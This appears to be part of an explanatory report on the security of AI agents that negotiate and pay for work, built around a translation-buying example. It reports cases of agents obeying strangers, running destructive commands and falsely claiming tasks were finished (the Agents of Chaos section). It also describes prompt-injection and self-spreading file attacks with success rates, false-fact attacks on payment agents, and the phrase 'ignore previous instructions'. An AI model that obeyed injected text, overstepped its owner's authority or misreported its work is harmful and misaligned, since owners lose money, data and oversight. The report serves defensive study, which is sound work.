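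*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite result for longer games in which people knew that their opponent was a computer. This result is probably the better guide to how a firm's agent would behave, because an agent trained only to earn more has no reason to sacrifice money for fairness. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that refusal also has less effect on extortioners that receive a bonus for out-earning others.

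Evolution can eliminate extortion because extortioners meet each other more often as their strategy spreads. Two extortioners end up defecting and earn 1 each, so more cooperative strategies can displace them. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) shows that generous strategies can replace extortionate ones in all but the smallest populations. But *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) shows that extortion can last if extortioners recognise one another. Someone who owns many agents could give them a secret sign, so that they cooperate with one another and extort everyone else.

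Changing partners is simpler. If an honest translator is available, switching gains the manufacturer 1.09 points a round, so it would recover a 10-point switching loss within ten rounds. However, the option to leave helps whichever side has better alternatives. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had more power than their partners. When partners were replaceable, powerful players who practised extortion earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't. Their partners earned 16.1. Similarly, losing one customer does little harm to a translator that has thousands.

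### Changing how an opponent learns

An agent that learns from its dealings is harder to practise against, but opponents can deliberately influence how it learns, which is called opponent shaping. For example, a translator might give a discount whenever the buyer's agent pays in advance, then start doing careless work once advance payment has become a habit.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) traces the idea to a 2018 method called LOLA, in which an agent takes its opponent's next learning step into account. LOLA works only if the opponent's learning rule is known, and it looks only one step ahead. A 2022 method, M-FOS, avoids both limits by having the agent play through many of the opponent's updates and learn what earns the most reward over the whole series.

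Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models, using two copies of the small model Gemma 2 2B. In the prisoner's dilemma, one copy updated after every game of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games, so it could learn how its moves affected what its opponent learned. The shaper averaged 3.96 points per round and its opponent 0.10, although the opponent could have earned about 1 by always defecting. Early in training the shaper cooperated often. It then cooperated less, held steady at a level that kept its opponent cooperating, and finally cooperated even less.

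The experiment allowed only one-word moves in simple games, so it doesn't show that a shaper could do this to a large commercial model in conversation. Most deployed agents also don't retrain after each deal. But an agent still learns from its counterparties if it keeps notes on past deals or its developer trains it on records of them.

Shaping can also benefit both sides. In a game where two players do best by coordinating, a shaper raised both players' average from 1.30 to 3.96. Piche and colleagues used a related method, Advantage Alignment, to train agents that resist exploitation. During training, an agent learns to favour moves that help its opponent when its own recent results have been good, and moves that hurt the opponent when they have been bad. Average rewards in the coin game were:

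| Type of agent | Paired with its own type | Paired with a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Always cooperative | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Trained with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

When the researchers froze the third type of agent and trained new opponents against it, the opponents learned to cooperate. A fixed strategy can therefore be safe even when opponents practise against it, if their most profitable reply is to deal fairly. The training isn't reliable yet, since two of eight runs still produced greedy agents and attempts with a different model family failed.

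### What open entry changes

In an open environment, victims can leave. But exploiters can return under new names to escape agents that punish greed, and they keep what they have learned. If a hundred firms run the same agent, an exploiter can make one practice offer to each and use the results against all of them, while each firm sees only one odd negotiation. The firms could detect this by pooling their records, but doing so would show competitors how they bargain.

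Using different models offers some protection, although they can share a weakness. Without retraining, the ring attack on KataGo won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But a human expert learned the tactic by studying the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time, and people have since used it against several other programs. An attacker that understands why a tactic works may therefore be able to adapt it to a new target. It is less clear how often tactics carry over between language models, because Wang, Politi and colleagues optimised a separate opponent for each target.

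### Making an agent harder to exploit

Randomising removes the pattern that an attacker would exploit. Suppose a translator with costs of $400 has learned that the manufacturer's agent accepts final offers of up to $800, so it asks for $800 and makes $400. If the agent instead sets its limit at $600 slightly more than half the time and at $800 otherwise, asking for $800 earns the translator a little less than $200 on average. Asking for $600 always earns $200, so the translator does better by charging less. The drawback is that the agent will often turn away an honest translator who can't work for less than $700. The agent should also draw its limit only once for each job, because otherwise a translator could keep trying under new names until the agent drew the higher limit.

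Frequent updates make an attacker's practice outdated. After KataGo's developer added examples of the ring attack to its training, the original attacker won none of 50 games in one test. The researchers then trained the attacker further, using about half as much computing power as before, and it won 47% of games against the updated program. Updates also have drawbacks for the defender, because each new version needs testing, and updates based on an agent's own deals give counterparties a chance to shape its behavior.

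If firms used a wider range of models, a single attack would work against fewer of them. A firm could also switch models from job to job, but it would have to test and maintain each one, and some might bargain worse than others. The Go results suggest that variety won't be enough if the models learned in similar ways.

Worst-case training prepares an agent for opponents that have learned to beat it. Most of the effort goes into finding those opponents. In the nine-round Go experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the program to resist them. The protection sometimes extends to other attackers, as *Imitating Opponent to Win* found in retrained victim agents. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting a program adapt while an attacker is still learning.

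A firm that rents a commercial model usually can't retrain it this way, but it can let a profit-seeking opponent practise exploiting its agent before real sellers do. It should repeat this test whenever the model or its instructions change. A test that finds no weakness doesn't rule one out, because a seller with a thousand potential victims may be able to afford a longer search.

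## Instructions hidden in other agents' messages

Agents that coordinate in ordinary language are especially exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants its own instructions in another agent through a message. A seller could use it to make a buyer's agent accept any price, hand over a customer list, or pass the same instructions to the next agent it meets, all without learning how the buyer's agent bargains.

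A properly built conventional ordering system reads a seller's price from a field meant for a number, so nothing the seller types there can make it email a file. A language model, however, receives its owner's instructions, the seller's messages and the web pages it retrieves as one stream of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give the owner's words more weight, but the model still has to judge which sentences to obey.

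The agent can't ignore every request from outsiders. A translator may reasonably ask for a glossary, a clearer scan of page 12 or two more days. An agent that refused all such requests would be hard to hijack but useless for hiring translators.

### Three reasons to send a file

Suppose a translation agent asks the manufacturer's agent for "the full client file". The same words can be a fair request, part of a deception or an injection, depending on why the manufacturer's agent complies.

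| | Why the buyer's agent sends the file | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate request | The translator needs the whole manual, and the owner has allowed the agent to share it | Nothing |
| False claim | The agent believes something untrue, such as that Japanese law requires translators to keep their clients' records | Checking the claim |
| Injection | The agent treats the translator's text as an order it must follow | Checking who has the authority to give the order |

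An agent that believes a false claim is still trying to serve its owner, while an agent that follows an injected instruction is carrying out someone else's orders. Deception and injection overlap when a translator pretends to be the owner, because the lie makes the translator's order seem to come from the owner.

The buyer's agent can also misread a legitimate request. The translator may use "client file" to mean the complete manual, while the agent takes it to mean the firm's records on its customers. If the agent has no access to those records, it can't send them, whether the request is an attack or a misunderstanding.

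### Google DeepMind's six traps

*AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, classifies hostile content into six types by what it targets. The examples here apply those types to the translation job.

| Type of trap | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | What the agent perceives | Text on the translator's website that people can't see but agents read |
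| Semantic manipulation | Its reasoning | A description full of authoritative praise, with no command in it |
| Cognitive state | Its memory and learning | A false note about a past job that the agent saves and relies on months later |
| Behavioural control | Its actions | Text that makes the agent send private files to the attacker |
| Systemic | Many agents at once | A false report of a shortage that sends every buyer to one translator |
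| Human-in-the-loop | The person in charge | A long technical summary that a tired owner approves without reading |

The taxonomy covers more than prompt injection because it includes praise and false reports, which contain no instructions. The evidence for the six types is uneven. In one study that Franklin and colleagues cite, instructions hidden in the code of 280 web pages changed models' summaries in 15% to 29% of cases. In another, injections partly took over agents in up to 86% of scenarios but achieved the attacker's whole goal much less often. Both studies date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models.

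The paper describes systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as more theoretical, but Franklin wrote on social media that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*. The evidence for some traps is indirect. For example, one systemic trap splits an instruction into harmless-looking fragments that become dangerous when several agents combine them, and the paper supports it mainly with similar attacks on single models.

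Identity checks could make some traps easier to set. If agents must identify themselves to websites, a dishonest site can show agents a hostile page and people a clean one. An owner who visited the site to find out what had gone wrong would see only the clean page.

### Two weeks of attacks on six agents

An attacker may not need to hide the instructions. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break six agents (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). All six agents used the OpenClaw software, four with Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an email account and its own virtual computer, on which it could run shell commands. Owners and other people could write to the agents by email or on the chat service Discord.

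The study describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who didn't own them, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe practices to one another. In one case, someone posed as an agent's owner. Several agents also reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

In the first case, a researcher gave another person's agent, Ash, a made-up password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email that mentioned the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but when she kept pressing, it suggested resetting its email account. She approved the reset twice. Ash reset the account and lost access to its mail, but didn't properly check that the secret was gone. It had treated a stranger's openly stated request as if it were an order from its owner.

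Five other attacks failed. The agents recognised an injection sent to several of them at once, and refused to help forge emails or to tamper with data by editing files directly. They also resisted an attempt at social engineering, or manipulating someone into granting access or taking a harmful action. When someone asked to look through their configuration files, agents warned one another that the request was suspicious.

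These cases show what can happen but not how often. In a later version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues state that they weren't trying to estimate failure rates. They also removed the usual limits on the agents' tools and ignored OpenClaw's advice to keep untrusted people off an agent's communication channels. An owner who uses an agent privately can follow that advice, but an agent that hires strangers has to let them write to it.

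### What the Moltbook studies counted

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Three studies searched its posts for attacks: *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) and *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Material classified | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
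| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from 9 days | Matching text patterns | 15,915 suspected attacks |
| *When Agents Talk* | 228,684 posts from 17 days | A language model, with expert review of posts it flagged as malicious | 1.48% malicious |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 394,221 posts and 2.1 million comments from 40 days | Similarity to 44,376 posts labelled by people | 7.2% malicious |

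Some of the malicious posts 10a Labs found tried to steal login keys or make agents install untrusted skills (files of instructions that extend what an agent can do). Its 1.48% estimate is better checked than the 7.2% figure, although the experts could not catch attacks that the language model had missed. Neither figure measures how many attacks worked.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues classed 31.9% of the suspected attacks they identified as social engineering and only 3.7% as prompt injection. Most of the rest were what they call API injection. The highest-scoring posts urged agents to free themselves from human control, and attack posts in general scored about six times as high as other posts.

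The ratio depends heavily on how the researchers sorted the posts. Their 3.7% comes to about 590 cases, but a separate scan of the same data found 5,105 matches for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", close to the number of social engineering cases. Some of those matches may be harmless discussions of security. One of their examples of prompt injection is actually a post about a flaw in the site's voting system, with code for exploiting it. That flaw is also a reason not to treat high scores as evidence that agents were persuaded. The safest conclusion is that open persuasion was common and that a filter that detects only hidden commands would miss much of it.

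People were behind much of the activity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) estimates how much from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, and a person prompting it will make them less regular. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's intervals by their mean. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 54.8% scored above 1, which Li took as a sign of human influence, and 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy. The rest were unclear. None of six widely reported episodes, such as the founding of a lobster religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

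Irregular timing can have other causes. Moltbook shut down for 44 hours during the study, and an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours over five days would score 1.45 if the calculation included that gap. But there is other evidence of human involvement. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, even though agents can post at any hour.

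A malicious post does the same harm to an agent that follows it whether a person or a program wrote it. Who wrote it still matters for interpreting the studies, because many of these attacks may have come from people rather than from other agents.

### How instructions spread

A compromised agent can pass instructions to other agents in its messages. It can also save them in memory and copy them into files it writes weeks later, or add them to a tool that other agents use. *EVOMAL* (2026) studies coding agents that write skills for later use, where one poisoned skill can lead to more poisoned skills.

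Instructions in a registry or shared file can reach many agents at once. Moltbook's agents fetched a file from the site every 30 minutes and followed it. Around 1 March, the site's operators rewrote the file to tell agents not to post just because time had passed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts fell by 48%, although they had only four days of data after the change. Anyone who took control of that file could have given orders to every agent that fetched it.

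Early experiments used emails. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one, Morris II, in which about one in five messages written by a compromised email assistant infected a new assistant. The experiment used models that are now obsolete.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested newer models in a harder setting for the attacker. Each assistant worked for a different person, had a private memory and could not contact the others. Only the ordinary files their users exchanged linked them. The attacker planted instructions in one file. An assistant that read it might save a goal in memory, and an instruction to send every file it wrote to the attacker's service, which returned the file with a fresh copy of the attack. The goals ranged from preferring a soft drink to repeatedly running the attacker's software.

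The researchers ran 36 simulated settings, with 3 to 12 assistants each, twice for every model.

| Model | Assistants that adopted the goal | Runs in which the attack passed through a chain of at least four assistants | Chance that a clean assistant adopted the goal after reading a poisoned file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 94% |
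| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 100% |

The researchers tuned the attack to each model, then tested it on new goals and settings, so these success rates are for an attacker that adapts to its target. The assistants' only defence was the model's own judgement, since OpenClaw doesn't screen what an agent saves and lets it contact public websites by default.

The attack was more expensive to develop against stronger models. Developing it against GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 trial jobs. The researchers stopped working on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. At that point, the attack was reaching a second assistant about 20% of the time. Luna had looked similarly resistant at that stage.

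### When an attack grows

Suppose each compromised agent reaches *c* others before its owner repairs it, and each of those accepts the instructions with probability *p*. A compromised agent then compromises *c* × *p* more on average. The attack grows if this product is greater than one and dies out if it is less than one.

With *c* = 20 and *p* = 0.10, each compromised agent compromises two more, so the tenth generation has 1,024. With *p* = 0.04, each compromises 0.8 more on average, so one compromised agent leads to 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 in total, including itself. A fairly small improvement in resistance stops the growth, but the attacker can restart it by reaching more than 25 others from each compromised agent, which is easier where anyone can message anyone.

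An attack can still compromise many agents in a population below the threshold. If an attacker first compromises 1,000 agents through a popular registry, and each compromised agent goes on to compromise an average of 0.8 others, the expected number of victims is about 5,000 in total. A single agent that receives 20 hostile messages, each with an independent 4% chance of success, has a 56% chance of being compromised at least once.

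The model also assumes that agents are alike. In larger simulations with 30 assistants, *Share-Borne AI Virus* found that 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the top 20% caused 69% of the spread. Attacks may therefore die out several times before one reaches a well-connected agent and spreads widely. Even if all agents are alike, with *c* = 20 and *p* = 0.10, an attack that starts from one agent has about an 18% chance of dying out by luck.

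The value of *p* also varies across a population. An average of 4% could mean that one model almost always accepts and the others never do. The attack can then still spread among agents that run the vulnerable model and mostly deal with one another. Growth slows as the attack runs out of new victims. In the larger simulations, assistants infected early on each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, but this number later fell below one.

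Files can keep spreading instructions after the agents that wrote them have recovered. One file infected new readers over 41 time steps and led, directly or indirectly, to 22 of the 30 infections in its run. Counting only the contacts of compromised agents would miss this spread.

Instructions can change as agents pass them on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that agents spread by persuading one another. In one chain, an appeal for American dominance turned into concern for the stability of the Linux computers the agents ran on. The message kept spreading but no longer served its original purpose.

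Their results are more reassuring than those for shared files. Harmful ideas spread less than harmless ones, and in a team of coding agents, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not adopt an ideology of AI supremacy, although Gemini 3 Flash did. An agent has to be persuaded to adopt an ideology, whereas one that reads a poisoned file only has to treat an instruction as routine. The attack through files also used an outside service to repair its wording.

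### Quarantine without an owner

The owner of a closed system can disconnect its agents, search their memories and files for the planted text, and restore clean copies.

Nobody can do this among strangers. If the manufacturer discovers that its agent has sent poisoned files to 20 translators, it can clean its own agent and warn the translators, but it can't delete the files from their computers or make them check their agents' memories. Some translators may have stopped paying attention to their agents. If one of those agents sends a poisoned file back, the file can compromise the manufacturer's agent again.

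*AgentWorm* (2026) adds this kind of clean-up and reinfection to the growth model. If each agent deals with five others per cycle and has a 5% chance of being cleaned, new infections initially occur 21 to 32 times as fast as repairs. The two rates eventually balance, so the attack never disappears. These figures come from a model, not an observed outbreak, and in that model owners don't become more careful after hearing about the attack.

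Platforms can carry out part of a quarantine. When Moltbook shut down, it cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Li found that four accounts had been producing 32.1% of comments and that their share fell to 0.5% after the site intervened. But a platform can't erase what agents have saved on their owners' computers, just as a registry that removes a poisoned tool can't uninstall copies people have already installed.

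### What the defences cost

Four defences limit what an outsider's text can do, and each makes the agent less useful in a different way.

| Defence | What an attacker can still do | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Separating the owner's instructions from outside text | Make a harmful request that looks reasonable | The agent may ignore useful requests that nobody expected |
| Narrow permissions | Misuse any access that the job requires | Someone has to approve exceptions |
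| Structured messages | Hide instructions in the delivered work | Questions that don't fit the form go unanswered |
| Signed tools | Sign a harmful tool with its own key | Updates wait until someone has reviewed them |

Labels that tell the model which text to trust are the weakest form of separation, because the model can still ignore them. A stricter design has one model without tools read the translator's messages and pass only a price, a date and a number of pages to a second model, which can use tools but never sees the messages. A translator can still lie about the price or the date, but can't put a command in either field. The finished manual is harder to handle because it must be free text. The firm can have a model without tools check it, and ordinary software can then move the file without interpreting it.

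Permissions protect the owner even after an attacker has fooled the model. In the file-sharing attack, blocking unapproved internet addresses would have cut off the outside service. The assistants would then have had to copy the instructions themselves, which they did less accurately. However, an agent that hires strangers has to contact new addresses regularly. If it asks the owner about each one, the owner may start approving them without looking, a habit that human-in-the-loop traps exploit.

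A signed tool, like a signed agent card, is only as trustworthy as whoever signed it. The publisher may also change the instructions later, as Moltbook's operators legitimately did. An agent can keep using a reviewed version, but it will then miss security fixes.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* tested another defence, a classifier that checks whether an instruction in an agent's memory seems to come from someone other than its user. It caught every infected memory produced by the main attack, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. The harmless memories all resembled instructions, so the rate of false alarms should be lower in ordinary use. The detection rate is probably too optimistic, because the researchers developed the attack on assistants without the classifier. An attacker that knew about the classifier could keep rewording the instructions until some got through.

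Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune to the self-spreading ideas they tested. A warning is easy to add, but it could also make agents suspicious of honest counterparties, as a warning about liars did in the experiments on reaching agreement. Rewording every message has a bigger drawback, because it can spoil the agents' work, as it did for the ChatDev team.

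The manufacturer can combine several of these defences with little effort for a single job. It can give its agent the manual but no customer records, accept quotes only through a form, and open the finished translation on a computer that holds nothing else. The agent still needs a way to pay, so an attacker that gets past these defences can try to redirect the $1,000.

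## What a signed payment proves and how losses are limited

Suppose the manufacturer's agent pays $950 for the Japanese manual and the payment record is flawless. Every signature is valid, the price is within the owner's $1,000 limit, and the money has reached the seller named in the order. The purchase may still be a fraud, because people who call a payment "valid" can mean four different things:

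1. A particular key signed the record.
2. The manufacturer owns that key.
3. The manufacturer authorised this purchase.
4. The purchase serves what the manufacturer wanted.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. An impostor can register its own key under the manufacturer's name. A thief who copies the manufacturer's real key can sign for purchases the firm never authorised. An owner can also authorise a purchase because a seller lied about it.

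Cryptography alone establishes only the first claim. The second requires someone to vouch for the link between the key and the firm. The third depends on what the owner saw and agreed to. The fourth depends on facts that no signature can establish, such as whether the Japanese is good.

### Buying a translation through AP2

AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles. In this purchase, the manufacturer's agent is the shopping agent and the translator is the merchant. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment, and the merchant's payment processor collects the money. The fifth role is the trusted surface, a screen where the owner reviews and approves purchases. Ordinary code must run this screen because AP2 treats any agent as a potential attacker.

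If the owner is present, the two agents agree on terms, and the translator signs a checkout, which records the job and its price. The buyer's agent then drafts a checkout mandate for the translator, which covers what the firm is buying, and a payment mandate for the wallet, which covers how the firm will pay. Both mandates contain a cryptographic fingerprint of the signed checkout, so nobody can reuse them for a different job or price.

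The trusted surface shows the owner the details and gets their approval. The wallet checks the payment mandate and releases a payment credential that works only for this checkout. The translator confirms that the checkout mandate matches what it signed, and the processor takes the money. Both issue signed receipts.

The owner can also approve conditions in advance, then be absent when the agent makes the purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The owner signs open mandates, which contain the conditions and identify the agent's key. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs closed mandates with that key, and the wallet and the merchant check that the purchase meets the conditions. If the merchant is unsure it can meet the request, it can require the owner to return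 and confirm.

| Who signs what | What the signature supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Translator, the checkout | The holder of the translator's key offered this job at this price | Whether it can translate |
| Owner, closed mandates | Claims 1 to 3, for this exact job | Whether the owner understood the terms |
| Owner, open mandates | Claims 1 to 3, for any purchase that meets the conditions | Whether the owner would have chosen this one |
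| Agent, closed mandates | The agent that the owner named picked this purchase | Why it picked it |
| Translator and processor, receipts | They accepted or rejected the order and the payment | Whether the work ever arrived |

The owner's signatures support claims 2 and 3 only if the other parties can link the signing key to the owner. AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign for the owner if the provider is on a trusted list. Both claims then depend on trusting that provider.

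The mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but AP2 leaves the outcome for others to decide. The evidence may even hurt a deceived buyer, since it shows the owner agreed to the purchase.

### Flaws around the signatures

An attacker can often defeat the second and third claims without forging anything. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) examines AP2's sample code and two systems for trading agents, CoralOS and Fetch.ai's uAgents. It lists 33 flaws that attackers can exploit whichever model an agent runs on.

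For example, uAgents stores its private keys unencrypted in an ordinary file. Anyone who copies the file can sign as the agent, so its signatures support only the first claim. CoralOS requests payment addresses from a remote server and accepts whatever comes back. In AP2's sample code, two requests that arrive together can both spend the same payment token. When Louck reproduced this kind of race with two processes, the double payment went through in 30% to 57% of trials, and in every trial when the requests were precisely timed. Even without an attacker, restarting a new uAgents agent cuts it off from money it has already received, because it saved a different key from the one it created for its wallet.

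Few of these flaws had fixes when the study appeared in July 2026. CoralOS version 1.4.0 fixed one of the 11 flaws found in CoralOS, a race condition involving budgets. Three of the 14 AP2 flaws occur only in the Python sample, and the Go version handles those steps correctly. Google's bug-reward programme had declined the AP2 reports, while CoralOS and Fetch.ai had not yet responded. Louck found nearly all the AP2 flaws by reading code and confirmed only one on a running system, so the study doesn't show that any shop is vulnerable. But developers often start from sample code, and any who copy this code would also copy its flaws.

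In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) looked more widely at how companies might deploy AP2. They listed 48 threats and rated eight of them high. No complete public deployment existed, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

One attack produces an authorisation that the user never meant to give. The user asks an agent to buy a camera for at most $50. An update has loosened the agent software's rule for comparing mandates with requests. The merchant claims in its terms that a $50 purchase may need $80 of "headroom", and its quote gives a range of $50 to $80 without naming who will receive the money. The software accepts both changes, and the approval screen presents them as routine. The user approves, and the merchant charges $80 for the same camera, with all the signatures valid.

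Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, warn when the mandate would allow payment to anyone, and refuse a maximum above the user's stated limit. This should stop the attack if the software still has the original request to compare with.

In another attack, a payments platform keeps many shops' payment tokens in shared storage without recording which shop each token belongs to. A dishonest shop can then obtain a token that belongs to a rival's customer, and the log shows only that the platform issued it. These demonstrations show what can go wrong in a system with particular weaknesses, but not how many real systems will have them.

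### A valid payment for the wrong thing

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested whether a seller can defeat the fourth claim using only the text of a product listing. They tried three attacks on AP2's unmodified sample agent for purchases in which the owner is present.

| What the seller's text does | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to look up another customer's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 attempts |
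| Tells the agent to change the order, for example by adding an item or raising a price | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 |
| States that the cheaper product is discontinued and a dearer one has replaced it | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73% of 90 |

The first two attacks are prompt injections, and the researchers improved their wording over three rounds. In the first round, these attacks worked only 32% and 14% of the time. The third attack contains no instruction, but it makes a false claim that leads the agent to reason its way to the wrong purchase. A translator could do the same by writing that its $600 service no longer accepts manuals and that its $950 service now handles them. A filter can't simply remove such sentences, because honest sellers discontinue products too.

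The false fact worked on all 17 Google models tested, at rates from 23% to 73%. More capable models weren't reliably safer. The false fact worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 62% of the time, but on the older Flash-Lite model only 23%. The rate was 41% for GPT-5.5 and about 1% for Claude Opus 5, which often offered to check availability with the merchant or suggested a third product. A model can therefore learn to treat a seller's statement as something to verify, but a buyer can't infer this ability from the model's price or maker.

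The attack also works outside AP2. The sentence changed the purchase in all 30 trials with Fetch.ai's uAgents and in 29 of 30 with CoralOS. Without the sentence, the agents chose the cheaper product every time.

Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat. When the assistant read the same sentence on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in 12 of 12 trials. A stronger version of the assistant did so in 11 of 13 trials, and in one of the other two it identified the text as an attack. The samples are small, but the difference is large, and agents get most of their information about sellers from pages they fetch.

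When the paper appeared, Google had accepted the leak of payment details as a moderate-severity bug and was working on a fix. It was still reviewing the attack that uses a false fact.

### What A-VIP can and cannot catch

The same paper proposes a defence called A-VIP, which checks the transaction and mostly ignores the seller's wording. It has a different check for each attack.

A-VIP protects payment details by preventing the agent from naming a customer when it asks the wallet for a payment method. The agent instead receives a single-use token tied to its own user's session, so it cannot follow an instruction to fetch someone else's details.

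A-VIP records each product and price when the agent sees them. It rejects an order if an item or price doesn't match this record, the total doesn't add up, or the money would go to someone other than the seller that showed the product. In the tests, these checks blocked the first two kinds of attack without blocking any legitimate orders.

The first two checks accepted all 68 orders that resulted from a false fact. This was correct under their rules, because each order contained a real product at its listed price. A-VIP has a third check for these cases, which asks the user to confirm when the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one that meets the request, and it flagged all 68 orders.

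The third check also interrupts honest purchases. Louck and colleagues tested 24 requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. A-VIP asked for confirmation in all 16 cases without a stated budget and in none of the eight with one. They conclude that stating a budget removes the interruptions without weakening the protection. This is hard to accept for the translation job, because if a $1,000 budget counts as approval, a seller can move the agent from a $600 offer to a $950 one without the agent's user being asked to confirm.

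A-VIP also can't catch a bad product that is the cheapest on offer, and it depends on users reading its questions. Both weaknesses matter more for services than for goods. Two listings for the same shoe offer the same product, but the cheapest translation is often cheap because it is worse, so a careful buyer would face a question nearly every time.

### Limits that work against any seller

Even if nothing can guarantee a good purchase, the manufacturer can limit its loss on a bad one. The following measures do this without anyone having to judge beforehand whether the translator is honest.

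| Measure | Effect on the $1,000 job | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The loss can't exceed the cap | Larger purchases wait for the owner |
| Escrow | The buyer can recover the money if the fault shows before release | The seller waits, and both depend on an arbiter |
| Ten stages of $100 | The loss is $100 if each fault shows before the next payment | A pause at every stage |
| Cooling-off period | The buyer can cancel if the fault shows in time | The seller's money is idle, and buyers can abuse the right |
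| Deposit | Cheating stops being profitable | Idle capital, exclusion of poor newcomers, and an arbiter |
| AgentValve | The loss can't exceed the trust that leads to the attacker | Exclusion of sellers without contacts |

A spending cap is the simplest way to limit losses because the buyer can set one without anyone else's agreement. In AP2, an open mandate can include conditions such as a spending cap and a list of permitted payees. AP2's designers rely on these conditions to limit what a manipulated agent can do, but someone has to fill them in, and the sample agent that Louck and colleagues attacked leaves them empty.

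The conditions were also tested on corrupted orders from 27 models. The list of payees stopped all 634 redirected payments. A ceiling set at the price of the requested product stopped all 534 inflated prices and all 567 switches to a more expensive product, but none of the 597 orders with an added item, because the total hadn't changed. A ceiling well above that price would also have let the more expensive products through.

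When an agent looks for strangers to buy from, the owner can't list approved payees in advance, because they don't yet know who the seller will be. The owner could instead let the agent find candidates, then approve one by name. This takes some of the time the owner hoped to save, though one approval can cover a series of payments.

The cap should also apply to the combined daily payments to all new sellers. A limit of $1,000 per purchase still allows ten bad purchases in an afternoon, and a limit per seller fails if one seller uses ten names. If the combined limit is $1,000 a day and the owner checks the account once a week, the firm can lose at most $7,000 to new sellers before anyone notices.

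### Escrow, stages and waiting periods

In escrow, a third party or a program holds the buyer's money until the seller has delivered. *SoK* describes two such systems for agents. In Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol, agents sign terms, place the payment and the work in escrow, and wait for an evaluator agent to decide whether the work meets the terms. ERC-8183, a proposed standard for blockchains, likewise gives each job a client, a provider and an evaluator. The proposal cites more than $3 million of trade between agents without escrow or verification, though nobody has audited this figure.

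An evaluator makes escrow usable for work that a program can't check, such as translating a manual. But the translator can bribe the evaluator, secretly own it, or hide instructions for it in the translated manual. If the evaluator is wrong or corrupt, escrow only delays the theft.

The two sides could do without an evaluator by locking the money until both agree to release it. But the manufacturer, which already has the translation, can refuse to release the money unless the translator accepts half. A translator who has delivered a useless translation can likewise refuse to release a refund unless the manufacturer gives up half. Whoever can wait longer has the advantage, and that will often be the dishonest party if it runs hundreds of these deals at once.

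Staged delivery reduces the amount at risk. If the manufacturer divides the manual into ten parts and pays $100 for each on delivery, a translator who disappears can take at most $100. Sending one part at a time also limits how much of the unreleased manual a thief can get. ERC-8183 allows staged payments through optional add-ons.

Stages also help when a fault is hard to spot. Suppose every part is worthless, and a check after each payment has an independent 25% chance of revealing this, at which point the manufacturer stops. The translator then collects on average

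100 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … + 0.75⁹) ≈ $377

instead of $1,000. With no checks at all, the translator still gets everything. Each handover takes time, however, and a half-finished manual may be worth little if the next translator has to redo it for consistency. A translator can exploit this by doing good work until the buyer depends on it, then raising the price.

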